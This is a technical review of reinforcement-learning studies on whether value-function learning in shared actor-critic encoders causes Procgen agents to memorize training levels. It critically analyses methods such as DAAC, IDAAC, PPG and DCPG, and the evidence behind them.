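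### Limits of the mutual-information estimates

Calculating these quantities exactly for a trained network would require the full probability distribution over its features, which nobody has, so Garcin and colleagues estimated them from nearest neighbours. For level identity, the method measures the distance from each feature vector to its near neighbours from the same level, then counts how many vectors from any level lie within that distance. They collected 65,536 steps of play on the training levels and sampled 4,096 of those steps, about 20 per level. They report broadly the same results with other numbers of neighbours and other distance measures.

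They also acknowledge that the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in images. The size of this problem is visible in their own results. Two successive images $O$ and $O'$ come from the same level, so if each reveals a lot about the level, each must also reveal something about the other:

$$I(O;O') \;\ge\; I(O;L) + I(O';L) - H(L).$$

Their estimates put the level information in one image at roughly 3.5 nats, and $H(L)$ is at most 5.3 nats for 200 levels. Two successive images must therefore share at least 1.7 nats of information (2 × 3.5 − 5.3), but the plotted estimates of this shared information are below 1 nat. The true figure is probably much higher than 1.7 nats, because successive frames are nearly identical.

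The direction of a large change is therefore more trustworthy than its size. Features that are more spread out or have more active dimensions could change the estimate even if they contain the same information, so a rise of 324 per cent does not mean that the critic's features contain four times as much information about the next step. A simple check would be to train a classifier on each encoder's features to identify the level, then compare accuracy on held-out frames.

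### Tracing a value prediction to objects on the screen

Mutual information measures how much the features reveal about the level, but not which parts of the image reveal it. To identify those parts, Hilton and colleagues used attribution, which divides a network's output among the features that contributed to it. Their CoinRun agent had a shared network with five convolutional layers, and they trained the main version with PPO for around 2 billion steps on freshly generated levels.

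Let $a$ be the activations of a hidden layer for the current image, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the predicted value is $F(a)$. The method increases all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each one along the way:

$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(u\,a)\,du.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own sensitivity. The attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, the difference between the prediction and what the network would predict if every activation in the layer were zero. Hilton and colleagues grouped the attributions into a few recurring patterns and looked at the parts of the images that activated each pattern most strongly.

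In the main agent, the patterns corresponded to objects that matter in the game. Coins usually raised the predicted value, while saws and enemies usually lowered it. In the 100-level agent, the patterns corresponded to irrelevant background objects. This is the most direct evidence that a critic trained on few levels uses the scenery to predict value.

Backgrounds also affected the main agent, but through misperception rather than memorization of levels. At one point, its predicted chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The rise was too brief to change what the agent did.

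Hilton and colleagues trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes to test the effect of the number of levels. Two researchers judged eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on value made sense. For each training-set size, the table gives the average of the two agents' scores and the average of the four sets of judgements.

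| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so the first column of results mostly reflects how well they generalized. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, generalization improved but the features became no easier to interpret. Above 1,000, generalization and interpretability improved together.

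The judgements are rough. At 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of an agent's features interpretable, while the other rated only 8.75 per cent of the same features that way. The researchers could also guess the number of levels from how smooth the value curve was, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative". The scoring also penalized features that gave weight to the background, so by design it partly measured reliance on the background.

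Attribution can also mislead when cues occur together. Suppose coins and long walls both appear only at the end of a level, where the value should rise by 2 per cent. One network could add 1 per cent for each cue, while another could add 3 per cent for the coin and subtract 1 per cent for the wall. Both would make the same predictions, but the wall would appear to raise the value in the first network and lower it in the second.

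### A timer on the screen

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where moving right earns reward. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the scoreboard, as well as clouds and background textures that scroll past as the character advances.

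They then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they had stopped training the ordinary agents. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training improved scores on 11 unseen levels. The mean reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger residual one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains of about 10 per cent are probably real, but their modest size suggests that the timer caused only a small part of the failure on new levels.

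The scoreboard experiment shows that a policy can rely on a timer, but not that value learning causes this reliance. Policy gradients alone could teach an agent to use the timer, because knowing the time helps with the kind of speed-running that Bertran and colleagues described.

### Level-specific features without a critic

Song and colleagues then studied levels that differ only in appearance. They kept the rules, rewards and underlying states the same, and built each observation from two parts. One part shows the state the same way in every level. The other shows the same state scrambled in a way unique to that level. Equivalent states have the same true value in all levels, so a critic can predict values perfectly without telling the levels apart.

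Their simplest example is a linear control problem in which the agent pays a cost that is quadratic in the state and its actions. The state $s$ is a list of 100 numbers, and the observation in level $\theta$ is

$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c\,s \\ W_\theta\,s \end{bmatrix},$$

where $W_c$ is the same everywhere and $W_\theta$ produces 1,000 numbers that depend on the level. If $P$ is the best rule for choosing actions from the true state, then for a single training level every policy of the form

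$$K = \begin{bmatrix}\alpha\,P W_c^\top & (1-\alpha)\,P W_\theta^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

chooses the same optimal actions, whatever the number $\alpha$. Only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ ignores the level-specific part and is sure to work in a new level. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step version of the problem that gradient descent does not remove the level-specific part. In experiments on the full problem, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

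These agents learned from the exact gradient of the cost, without a value network or value targets, yet they still learned to use features that failed on new levels. Finding such features in a policy's encoder therefore doesn't show that value learning caused them.

How much an agent memorizes also depends on its architecture. In another test, Song and colleagues showed convolutional agents only the level-specific half of the observation, so they could succeed only by memorizing. The smallest network could memorize 30 levels of the linear control problem but not 50. A residual network of similar size could memorize two but not five, and a larger residual network could not memorize even two. Hilton and colleagues had removed the residual connections from their CoinRun network to make it easier to interpret, which may also have made memorization easier. Raileanu and Fergus used a residual network,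 so the CoinRun and Ninja results are not directly comparable.

### Changing the background and removing features

If a shared encoder contains level information, the policy could use it but may not. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the image or the features and see whether the agent's actions change.

Raileanu and Fergus collected 1,000 observations from 20 training levels in each of Ninja, Jumper and Climber, and made ten copies of each observation with different backgrounds. Changing the background affected DAAC's policy features less than those of PPO and PPG trained on the same number of levels. It also affected DAAC's predicted advantages less than PPO's and PPG's predicted values, but this is weak evidence because advantages are usually much smaller than values, as in the Ninja example. Distances between feature vectors also depend on how large the features are.

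Raileanu and Fergus found no significant difference between the methods in the change in action probabilities, which matters most for generalization. They consider the result inconclusive because some Procgen actions have the same effect. In Ninja, for instance, two actions move the player to the right, so shifting probability from one to the other changes the measurement but not the behaviour. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions would fix this, and comparing the agents' scores with changed backgrounds would be even better.

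Hilton and colleagues identified the direction in the hidden layer that represented saws and edited the next layer's weights so that this direction no longer affected it. Over 10,000 test levels, the share in which the agent died by hitting a saw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised deaths from them from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. The policy therefore used these features, although not exclusively. The original agent hit a saw in 32.2 per cent of levels when saws were invisible, so the edited agent still had other ways to detect them.

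These edits changed the main agent's object features. The equivalent test for memorization would remove the background features from the 100-level agent. If only the critic relies on them, its value predictions should get worse on the training levels while the agent plays as well as before. If the policy relies on them too, the agent should start to fail levels it used to complete.

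## Experiments that keep value gradients out of the policy's encoder

The most direct way to test whether value learning harms the policy is to stop the value loss from changing the policy's features. Giving the policy and value function separate encoders does this, but early attempts on Procgen failed. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) reported that sharing parameters was critical in these games, and agents with two plain, separate networks made no visible progress on many of them. Raileanu and Fergus concluded that the actor's encoder needs a denser training signal than the policy gradient provides, and they looked for one that would not reward level-specific features.

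### Two networks and an advantage head

Their algorithm, decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), uses two networks with no parameters in common. The value network outputs $V_\phi(s)$. The policy network has one encoder and two heads, one for the action probabilities and one for $A_\theta(s,a)$, a prediction of the advantage of an action. On Procgen, each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy collects a batch of play, as in PPO.
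2. The value network's estimates give an advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ for every step, also as in PPO.
3. The policy network makes one pass over the batch.
4. The value network makes nine passes over the same batch, to reduce its squared prediction error.

In the third step, the policy network maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + 0.01\,S_\pi - 0.25\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[(A_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \hat A_t)^2\bigr],$$

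where $J_\pi$ is PPO's policy objective and $S_\pi$ is the entropy bonus. Ordinary PPO makes three passes for both the policy and the value function. Raileanu and Fergus chose the new schedule by search, and nine was the largest number of value passes they tried.

In the Ninja example, advantages differ far less between the two levels than values do, so the actor's encoder gains much less from recognizing the level. But this holds only if the critic is accurate. Suppose the discount is 0.99 and the critic gives both opening screens their average value but is right everywhere else. Then, for any $\lambda$, the advantage estimates for the usual action would be about 0.9 too high in the short level and about 0.9 too low in the long one. The policy network could fit those targets only by telling the levels apart. If the critic memorizes levels, the actor may therefore not have to, which could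 be one benefit of the nine passes. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

DAAC also leaves two of the three candidate causes in place, because the actor's encoder still has to fit targets that come from bootstrapped estimates and keep changing during training. The main difference is that these targets are advantages rather than values.

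### Hiding the order of observations

A second version, invariant DAAC (IDAAC), tries to remove information about the time left from the actor's features. It adds a small network called a discriminator, which receives the features of two observations from the same episode and outputs a probability $D$ that the first one came earlier. The discriminator learns to get the order right, while the encoder learns to keep it uncertain by minimizing

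$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D).$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $D = 0.5$. It is 1.20 when the discriminator gives one order a probability of 90 per cent. The two networks train alternately, each while the other stays fixed. The value network has no such loss, so it can represent time freely.

Features that don't reveal the order of frames can't encode the number of steps left, but they can still identify the level. A background colour that stays the same for a whole episode may reveal which level the agent is in, but it doesn't show which of two frames came first, so the loss doesn't penalize it. The loss can also penalize useful information. In Heist, the keys the agent holds show that a frame comes late in the episode, but they also determine which locks the agent can open.

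### Results on Procgen

Raileanu and Fergus trained each method on Procgen's easy setting with ten seeds. The table gives averages over all 16 games, with PPO's score set to 100 separately for training levels and new levels. UCB-DrAC, the previous best method, augments the training images.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 ± 8.0 | 139.7 ± 8.3 |
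| PPG | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

DAAC scored lower than PPG on the training levels but higher on new ones, as one would expect from an agent that memorizes less. Its lead on new levels comes from two games, BigFish and Plunder, where it scored 4.8 and 4.0 times as much as PPO. Over the other 14 games, DAAC nearly matched PPG on new levels (per-game averages of 130 and 131) despite scoring lower on training levels (112 and 134).

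The generalization gap shrank in 12 of the 16 games, but the individual scores show that this happened for different reasons.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new | DAAC, training | DAAC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

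In Ninja, the game that inspired the method, the gap grew from 1.4 to 2.0 because scores rose more on training levels than on new ones. In Plunder, PPO barely learned the training levels, so most of DAAC's gain there comes from better learning rather than better generalization. In Maze, the gap shrank only because DAAC did worse on the training levels. In Heist, DAAC's score on new levels is no better than Keshari's figure for random play.

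IDAAC's lead over DAAC on new levels is 1.4 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation between runs. Hiding the order of observations therefore accounts for little of the average gain over PPO. This was a mild test, because the best of the six weights tried for the loss that hides the order was the smallest, 0.001. Scores in some games changed more than the average. On new levels, the score rose from 20.7 to 23.3 in Plunder and from 7.8 to 8.3 in Climber, but fell from 28.6 to 27.9 in FruitBot.

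### Replacing one part at a time

Raileanu and Fergus built two altered versions of DAAC to find out which parts mattered. The first, DVAC, keeps the separate value network, but the extra head on the policy network predicts values instead of advantages. The second, AAC, is a single network that predicts both values and advantages. DAAC beat both versions on training and new levels in the four games shown in the main text. Across all 16 games, shown in an appendix, DAAC was ahead in most and about equal in CaveFlyer and Maze. Each version was trained with only five seeds, and the paper shows the results as learning curves without a table of scores.

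The comparison with DVAC is more informative. DAAC and DVAC both have a separate critic, and both train the actor's encoder on moving bootstrapped targets, so they differ mainly in whether those targets are values or advantages. This is some of the best evidence that the content of the value target matters, but it has two weaknesses. Values are usually much larger than advantages, so a value head with the same loss weight would send larger gradients into the encoder, regardless of what information predicting values requires. DAAC also did better on the training levels, so part of its lead on new levels may come from learning faster. Comparing the two agents at the same training score would help show whether it does.

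AAC differs from DAAC in three ways: its value gradients reach the policy's features, it has about half as many parameters, and it can't easily give the critic more passes over the data than the actor. Its lower scores show that adding an advantage head to PPO is not enough to match DAAC, but they don't show which of these differences is responsible.

Researchers still use the full DAAC method, including its advantage head. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts it for an agent whose expected return depends heavily on how far a run has progressed and how much budget remains. A critic most needs information about time in this kind of problem. Another recent Procgen study, *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), compares several critic designs under one actor, but it scores agents on their 200 training levels, so its results don't measure generalization.

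### Video backgrounds

Raileanu and Fergus also tested their methods on three simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, and catching a ball in a cup. The background of each task was a video, either a natural clip or a synthetic pattern, that changed with each episode. They trained agents on 80 per cent of the backgrounds and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. With ten seeds, DAAC and IDAAC scored higher than PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC in all three tasks with both kinds of video.

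The physics doesn't depend on the video, so a critic has less to gain from encoding the background than it does in Ninja. A familiar video could still indicate elapsed time if it always starts at the same frame. This may explain why the best weight for the time-order loss was 0.1 here, a hundred times the Procgen value. The best update schedule was also very different, with the value network training only once for every 32 policy updates, or about 15 times in a million steps at 2,048 steps per round. There were no DVAC or AAC runs on these tasks, so the results show that the method as a whole transfers, but not which part of it is responsible.

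### Separate networks without an advantage head

Experiments by Garcin and colleagues in 2025 cast doubt on the need for an extra head. They tested a version of PPO with separate actor and critic encoders and gave the actor no auxiliary target, so its encoder learned only from the policy objective. On Procgen, using the same schedule as DAAC, this version did better than shared PPO on both training and new levels, and adding an advantage head made no noticeable difference to its scores.

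Two encoders have about twice as many parameters as one, so Garcin and colleagues also varied the size of both versions, from 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters. A pair of separate encoders still outperformed a shared model with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the advantage. Cobbe and colleagues ran PPG with a single network and blocked the value gradient from the shared layers except in its occasional auxiliary phases. This version did almost as well as the one with two networks, which is further evidence that the advantage does not come from extra parameters.

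If an advantage head neither helps nor harms, DVAC would have scored lower than DAAC because predicting values harmed its encoder, not because it missed a benefit from predicting advantages. This inference supports the original argument, although it combines results from two implementations.

It also doesn't explain why the earlier separate networks failed. Raileanu and Fergus blamed sparse and noisy policy gradients, and measurements on Atari support the claim about noise. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) estimated the length of the noise in a single-sample gradient relative to the true gradient. At the end of training in three games, this ratio averaged 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value function. Averaging over a minibatch of 2,048 samples divides both ratios by about 45, which leaves the noise 4.9 times as long as the true gradient for the policy and 0.4 times as long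 for the value function. Learning an encoder from the policy gradient alone is therefore hard, but the separate PPO agents of 2025 managed it on Procgen.

The number of passes is a more likely explanation. Cobbe and colleagues found that one policy pass per batch was almost always optimal or close to it in PPG. Ordinary PPO did best with three, apparently because the additional passes gave the critic more training. If separate actor and critic networks are both trained for three passes, the actor may overfit each batch while the critic learns too slowly to give good advantage estimates. Running plain separate networks in the same code, once with three passes each and once with one actor pass and nine critic passes, would test this. The number of passes also confounds the comparison between shared and separate PPO.

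Training the policy can also interfere with the critic. Aitchison and Sweetser trained one network to fit both a sine wave and a cosine wave, and gradually added noise to the sine targets. The network's error on the cosine eventually increased too, but this did not happen with two separate networks. Some of the benefit of separate encoders may therefore come from a better critic. More accurate advantage estimates would also improve learning on the training levels, even if the actor memorized just as much.

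Garcin and colleagues found that adding an advantage head to PPG hardly changed scores, although the share of the images' level information that the actor's features kept fell from 75.5 to 63.3 per cent. So a large drop in level information need not improve generalization. They also trained the actor with MICo, an objective that makes the distance between two states' features reflect the difference in the states' values. In PPO, this raised the share of level information kept from 52.3 to 84.7 per cent, and MICo generally lowered scores. The lower scores seem to fit the value-target argument, but the features also lost information about which action the agent had taken, which a policy needs.

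### Sharing only the early layers

The policy and value function can also share part of an encoder. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2024) compared four layouts of a standard network with 15 convolutional layers in three blocks. They ran each layout on all 16 Procgen games with five seeds.

| Layout | Shared convolutional layers | Total convolutional layers | GPU hours per run |
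|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 15 | 3–4 |
| Late separation | 10 | 20 | 3–5 |
| Early separation | 5 | 25 | 3–5 |
| Full separation | 0 | 30 | 5–10 |

Scores on new levels did not rise steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, as they should have if value gradients did harm in every layer they reached. Late separation had the highest median and the highest interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of runs. Early separation did worse than late separation. Full separation had the highest ordinary mean. Late separation also did best on Crafter, a survival game with many achievements.

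Nafi and colleagues suggest that the first two blocks learn edges and parts of objects, which both the policy and the critic can use, so only the last block needs to specialize. They think separating the policy and critic earlier deprives most of the policy's layers of helpful value gradients. If they are right, value learning helps the lower layers and is mainly harmful near the output.

But the layouts differ in more than the number of shared layers. Full separation used DAAC's advantage head and trained the two networks in separate phases, while both partial layouts optimized a single joint loss. Nafi and colleagues tested each feature separately by adding it to early separation in four games. Separate phases helped in most of the games, and the advantage head helped in some, including Dodgeball and StarPilot, but neither helped consistently. The researchers didn't try both together because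 the result would have been close to full separation. Early separation may therefore have done poorly partly because of how it was trained.

Plunder was the one game in which only full separation worked. The player fires at enemy ships while a bar on the screen counts down to the end of the episode, giving the critic a direct measure of the time left. Nafi and colleagues compared the late-separation and full-separation agents using Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most affect a network's output. The late-separation policy responded to the whole bar, while the full-separation policy responded to the end of the bar and to the enemy ships. They infer that the value loss had made the late-separation policy focus on the timer, and recommend full separation whenever the screen contains such an obvious cue to value.

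The countdown works the same way in every level, so relying on it is not memorization. Relying on it could still displace features that the policy needs, which would be consistent with PPO's low score on Plunder's training levels, but the maps cover only two moments of play. PPG also trains its actor's encoder to predict values, and it scored 14.3 on new levels of Plunder, against 5.2 for PPO. Value gradients in the encoder therefore do not necessarily ruin the policy, even when a timer is visible.

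### The critic still affects the data

Even when the actor and critic have separate networks, the critic influences the actor through the advantages. This may explain why the separate actor's features contained 37 per cent more value information than a shared encoder's, although no value gradient reached them. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic might lead the policy to visit states whose images contain more information about value, or training on the advantages might cause the actor's encoder to extract more value information from the same images.

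The first explanation fits better, because the shared encoder and the separate actor both kept about 90 per cent of the value information in their images (standard errors of 2 and 4 points). Auxiliary objectives for the critic also changed the images that the agent collected. Training the critic with MICo made them more informative about value in most cases, and training it to predict the environment's dynamics made them more informative about actions. The level information in the images stayed about the same, as expected, because the game chooses the level, not the policy.

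Bootstrapping lets the critic influence behaviour. With Monte Carlo returns, an error in the critic's estimate for the current state shifts the advantages of all actions equally, so on average it doesn't favour any of them (leaving aside PPO's clipping). With $\lambda$-returns, estimates for later states also enter the advantage. At $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, overestimating only the next state by 1 raises the advantage of the action that leads there by 0.05, while overestimating every state that follows by 1 raises it by 0.98. Such errors push the policy towards parts of a level that the critic overvalues.

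Garcin and colleagues found that this influence on the data generally lowered scores. The agent did worse when they trained PPO's critic with MICo. When they also gave the actor an advantage head, which had made no difference by itself, scores rose sharply and the value information in the images fell. They suggest that some actor objectives could help by cancelling the critic's influence.

The evidence for this account is still indirect. The separate agent plays better than the shared one and so reaches different parts of the game, and its images could contain more information about value for that reason alone. The standard error of 4 points is also large enough to hide a moderate change in what the encoder extracts. Running both encoders on the same set of images would separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of the images.

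One of their measurements suggests that the data may not be the whole explanation. Training only the critic with MICo raised the share of level information kept by PPO's actor from 52.3 to 60.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points on each figure. The difference is slightly less than twice its own standard error, so it could be chance. If it is real, a critic can increase level information in the actor's features even when the two networks share no parameters and the critic directly affects the actor only through the advantages.

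## Experiments that change how the value function is trained

Phasic policy gradient (PPG) trains its policy's encoder to predict value, yet it scores higher than PPO on new levels in most Procgen games. It should do badly on those levels if learning to predict value makes an encoder worse for the policy. Later studies help show which parts of value learning do harm by changing how often PPG and similar agents learn value, on what data and with what loss.

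### How phasic policy gradient works

PPG has separate policy and value networks, but the policy network also has a second output head that predicts value. Cobbe and colleagues designed it to give the policy useful features from value learning without letting the two objectives disturb each other at every step. Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the agent plays and learns as in PPO, with one pass over each batch, and only the policy objective changes the policy network. After 32 such rounds, an auxiliary phase makes six passes over all the data from those rounds. It trains the policy network to minimize

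$$L^{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[(V_{\text{aux}}(s_t) - y_t)^2\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The first term trains the encoder to predict the value targets $y_t$, which stay fixed throughout the phase. The second uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the action probabilities close to those of $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy just before the phase began. The weight $\beta$ is 1. The extra head is used only to train the encoder, since the separate value network supplies the advantages.

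At the easy Procgen settings, the 32 rounds contain 524,288 steps, and a full run has about 48 auxiliary phases. Each phase makes 3,072 gradient updates, compared with 768 for ordinary PPO over the same 32 rounds, so PPG trains the policy's encoder on value four times as much. The targets are still bootstrapped values. But the encoder receives a new set of targets only 48 times instead of about 1,500, each set is 32 times as large, and the KL term limits changes to the policy.

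Cobbe and colleagues found that more auxiliary passes generally helped, but going beyond six added little. They also moved the value network's extra training from the auxiliary phase to the policy phase, which made agents only slightly worse. They concluded that in Procgen the policy benefits more from the shared features than from a more accurate critic. These experiments measured how fast agents learned and did not measure how well they played unseen levels.

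*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the two teams that generalized best to unseen levels in the NeurIPS 2020 Procgen competition both used variants of PPG. One of these teams recalculated all the value targets with the latest critic before each auxiliary phase, because the stored targets came from older critics. It also altered some of the training images and tuned its settings heavily, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well PPG works alone.

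### Higher scores on new levels, but larger gaps

Moon, Lee and Song compared PPG with other methods in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using 200 training levels and ten seeds. With PPO's average set to 100, PPG scored 136.7 on the training levels and 160.3 on new ones. It beat PPO on new levels in 14 of the 16 games.

However, PPG's generalization gap was larger than PPO's in 12 games, though sometimes by only 0.1. In Ninja, PPG scored 2.0 points higher than PPO on the training levels but only 1.0 higher on new ones. In Maze, both methods scored 5.3 on new levels. PPG clearly learns more that carries over to new levels, but these scores are weak evidence that it memorizes less.

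In the same runs, DAAC, which keeps value gradients out of the policy's encoder, averaged 136.7 on new levels, well below PPG. It scored 5.6 in Plunder, compared with the 20.7 that Raileanu and Fergus reported. Moon and colleagues used the same settings for every game and said that reproducing DAAC's original results required different settings for different games. Their results show that an agent that trains its policy's encoder on value can do better on new levels than one that doesn't.

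### A lower discount and a penalty on large values

Moon and colleagues suspected that the critic memorizes its training data, so they tried two ways of regularizing it in PPG. In the first, they trained the value function with a discount of 0.995 instead of 0.999. In the second, they added $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}V(s)^2$ to the critic's loss, with $\alpha = 0.05$, to penalize large predictions. They chose the new discount and $\alpha$ from three candidates each.

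Both changes helped. The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives these average scores relative to PPO:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 136.7 ± 4.4 | 160.3 ± 6.3 |
| PPG with a discount of 0.995 | 146.8 ± 1.4 | 168.0 ± 5.8 |
| PPG with a penalty on large values | 146.7 ± 2.6 | 169.9 ± 6.9 |

The scores rose at least as much on the training levels as on new ones, so the critic's restraint may simply have improved learning.

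The gain from a lower discount is also hard to explain by level length. In levels like those in the Ninja example, a lower discount makes recognizing the level more useful to the critic. Treating the two opening screens alike leaves a squared error of 0.016 at a discount of 0.999 but 0.29 at 0.995, because the lower discount reduces the value more over the 26 extra steps. If the agent also fails the longer level 30 per cent of the time, the error is 2.4 at 0.999 and 2.9 at 0.995.

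The analysis of bootstrapping offers a better explanation. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the error in the smoothest pattern of values shrinks at a rate of 0.091 when the discount is 0.995, but only 0.020 when it is 0.999, so targets lack this pattern for about a fifth as long with the lower discount. A lower discount also makes returns less noisy by reducing the weight of distant rewards, and we cannot tell from the average scores which effect mattered.

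The penalty on large values is almost the same intervention. For a lookup table trained on $\lambda$-returns under a fixed policy, the penalized values settle at the solution of

$$V = \frac{R}{1+\alpha} + \gamma' P V, \qquad \gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{1+\alpha\lambda}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, the effective discount $\gamma'$ is 0.9966, so the penalty acts like a discount between 0.995 and 0.999 combined with rewards about 5 per cent smaller. The two tests are nearly the same experiment, which may explain their similar scores. Moon and colleagues cite earlier work that proved a similar equivalence for TD learning on a fixed batch of data.

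Neither method let the critic become accurate by the end of training. Moon and colleagues wanted a restraint that would weaken as the agent learned.

### Training the critic less often

Delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG) returns to a single encoder shared by the policy and value heads. During the policy phase, it trains the policy and penalizes any change in the value outputs. After 32 rounds, it trains the value head on all the stored data, with a KL term to preserve the policy. It uses PPG's settings but doesn't need a second network or an extra value head.

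Because the critic changes only about 48 times in a run, information about distant rewards spreads slowly. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a fixed policy, and an exact fit to the targets in each auxiliary phase, the estimate for a state 100 steps before a reward would pass half its true value in the sixth phase, after about 3 million steps. A critic that fitted new targets every round would reach that point in about 100,000 steps. Moon and colleagues observed the expected delay in DCPG, whose predictions were too low early in training but reached the true values by the end in most games.

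DCPG averaged 148.9 on the training levels and 184.5 on new ones, 24 points ahead of PPG on new levels. About 93 per cent of that lead comes from BigFish, where DCPG scored 23.1 against PPG's 16.4, and Dodgeball, where it scored 6.7 against 3.6. PPO scores so low in these two games that dividing by its scores, as Moon and colleagues do, makes the gains very large. Over the other 14 games, DCPG's average lead is about 2 points. DCPG's generalization gap was larger than PPG's in ten of the 16 games and smaller in five.

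Moon and colleagues also report that DCPG's value network had higher stiffness than PPG's in 12 games, whatever the number of training levels. They interpret this as a sign of less memorization. But they measured stiffness over the first 8 million steps, when DCPG's predictions tend to be too low. Errors of the same sign increase stiffness even if the features stay the same. Raising the share of predictions that are too low from 70 to 90 per cent could quadruple the average stiffness. Comparing the gradients of the value predictions, leaving out the errors, would show whether the features had changed.

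### Better features or better advantages

A delayed critic could improve the features the policy uses or the advantages that train the policy. Moon and colleagues separated these two effects with a version called Separate DCPG. It keeps the delayed value head on the policy's encoder but takes its advantages from a second value network, which has its own encoder and trains every round as in PPG.

| Agent | Critic that trains the policy's encoder | Critic that supplies advantages | Training levels | New levels |
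|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | not delayed | not delayed | 136.7 ± 4.4 | 160.3 ± 6.3 |
| Separate DCPG | delayed | not delayed | 147.5 ± 1.9 | 174.4 ± 4.9 |
| DCPG | delayed | delayed | 148.9 ± 4.3 | 184.5 ± 5.2 |

(One of the paper's tables gives DCPG's training score as 152.7, but that is another variant's score in the rest of the paper.)

DCPG gains 24 points on new levels. Taking only the features from the delayed critic gives about 14 of them, and also taking the advantages from it gives the other 10. On the training levels, the change in features accounts for almost the whole gain.

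Separate DCPG's better features can't come from training the encoder on value less often, because PPG also trains it on value only once every 32 rounds, with the same number of passes. The two agents differ in their value targets, which PPG takes from a critic that changes every round and Separate DCPG takes from one that stays nearly constant for 32 rounds. Separate DCPG also penalizes changes in its value outputs during the policy phase. Its higher scores are therefore some evidence that steadier targets produce better features. However, the delayed targets also give less weight to distant rewards early in training, which could also explain the higher scores.

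### Larger and more varied batches

In the original PPG study, Cobbe and colleagues found that performance was worse when auxiliary phases were too frequent. They suspected that each phase disturbed the policy. But the interval between phases also determines how much data the encoder learns from in each phase. A phase run every two rounds has a sixteenth as much data as one run every 32 rounds, the usual interval.

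*PPG Reloaded* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examined these factors on all 16 Procgen games, testing both learning speed and performance on new levels. It found that frequent auxiliary phases with little data reuse can work as well as PPG's usual schedule, provided the data remain equally varied and the constraint on the policy equally strong. The interval between auxiliary phases was therefore not essential, contrary to the 2020 conclusion. The new version also reduced PPG's computation to roughly that of PPO.

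Garcin and colleagues repeated the batch-size experiment in 2025 and tracked what the actor's features contained. They enlarged the batch used for value training while keeping the number of gradient updates the same. The increase in level information came mainly from PPG's additional updates. But agents' scores and the value information in their features rose only when the updates used large, varied batches. They conclude that training on such batches gives the encoder value information that holds across levels, and that this information improves play.

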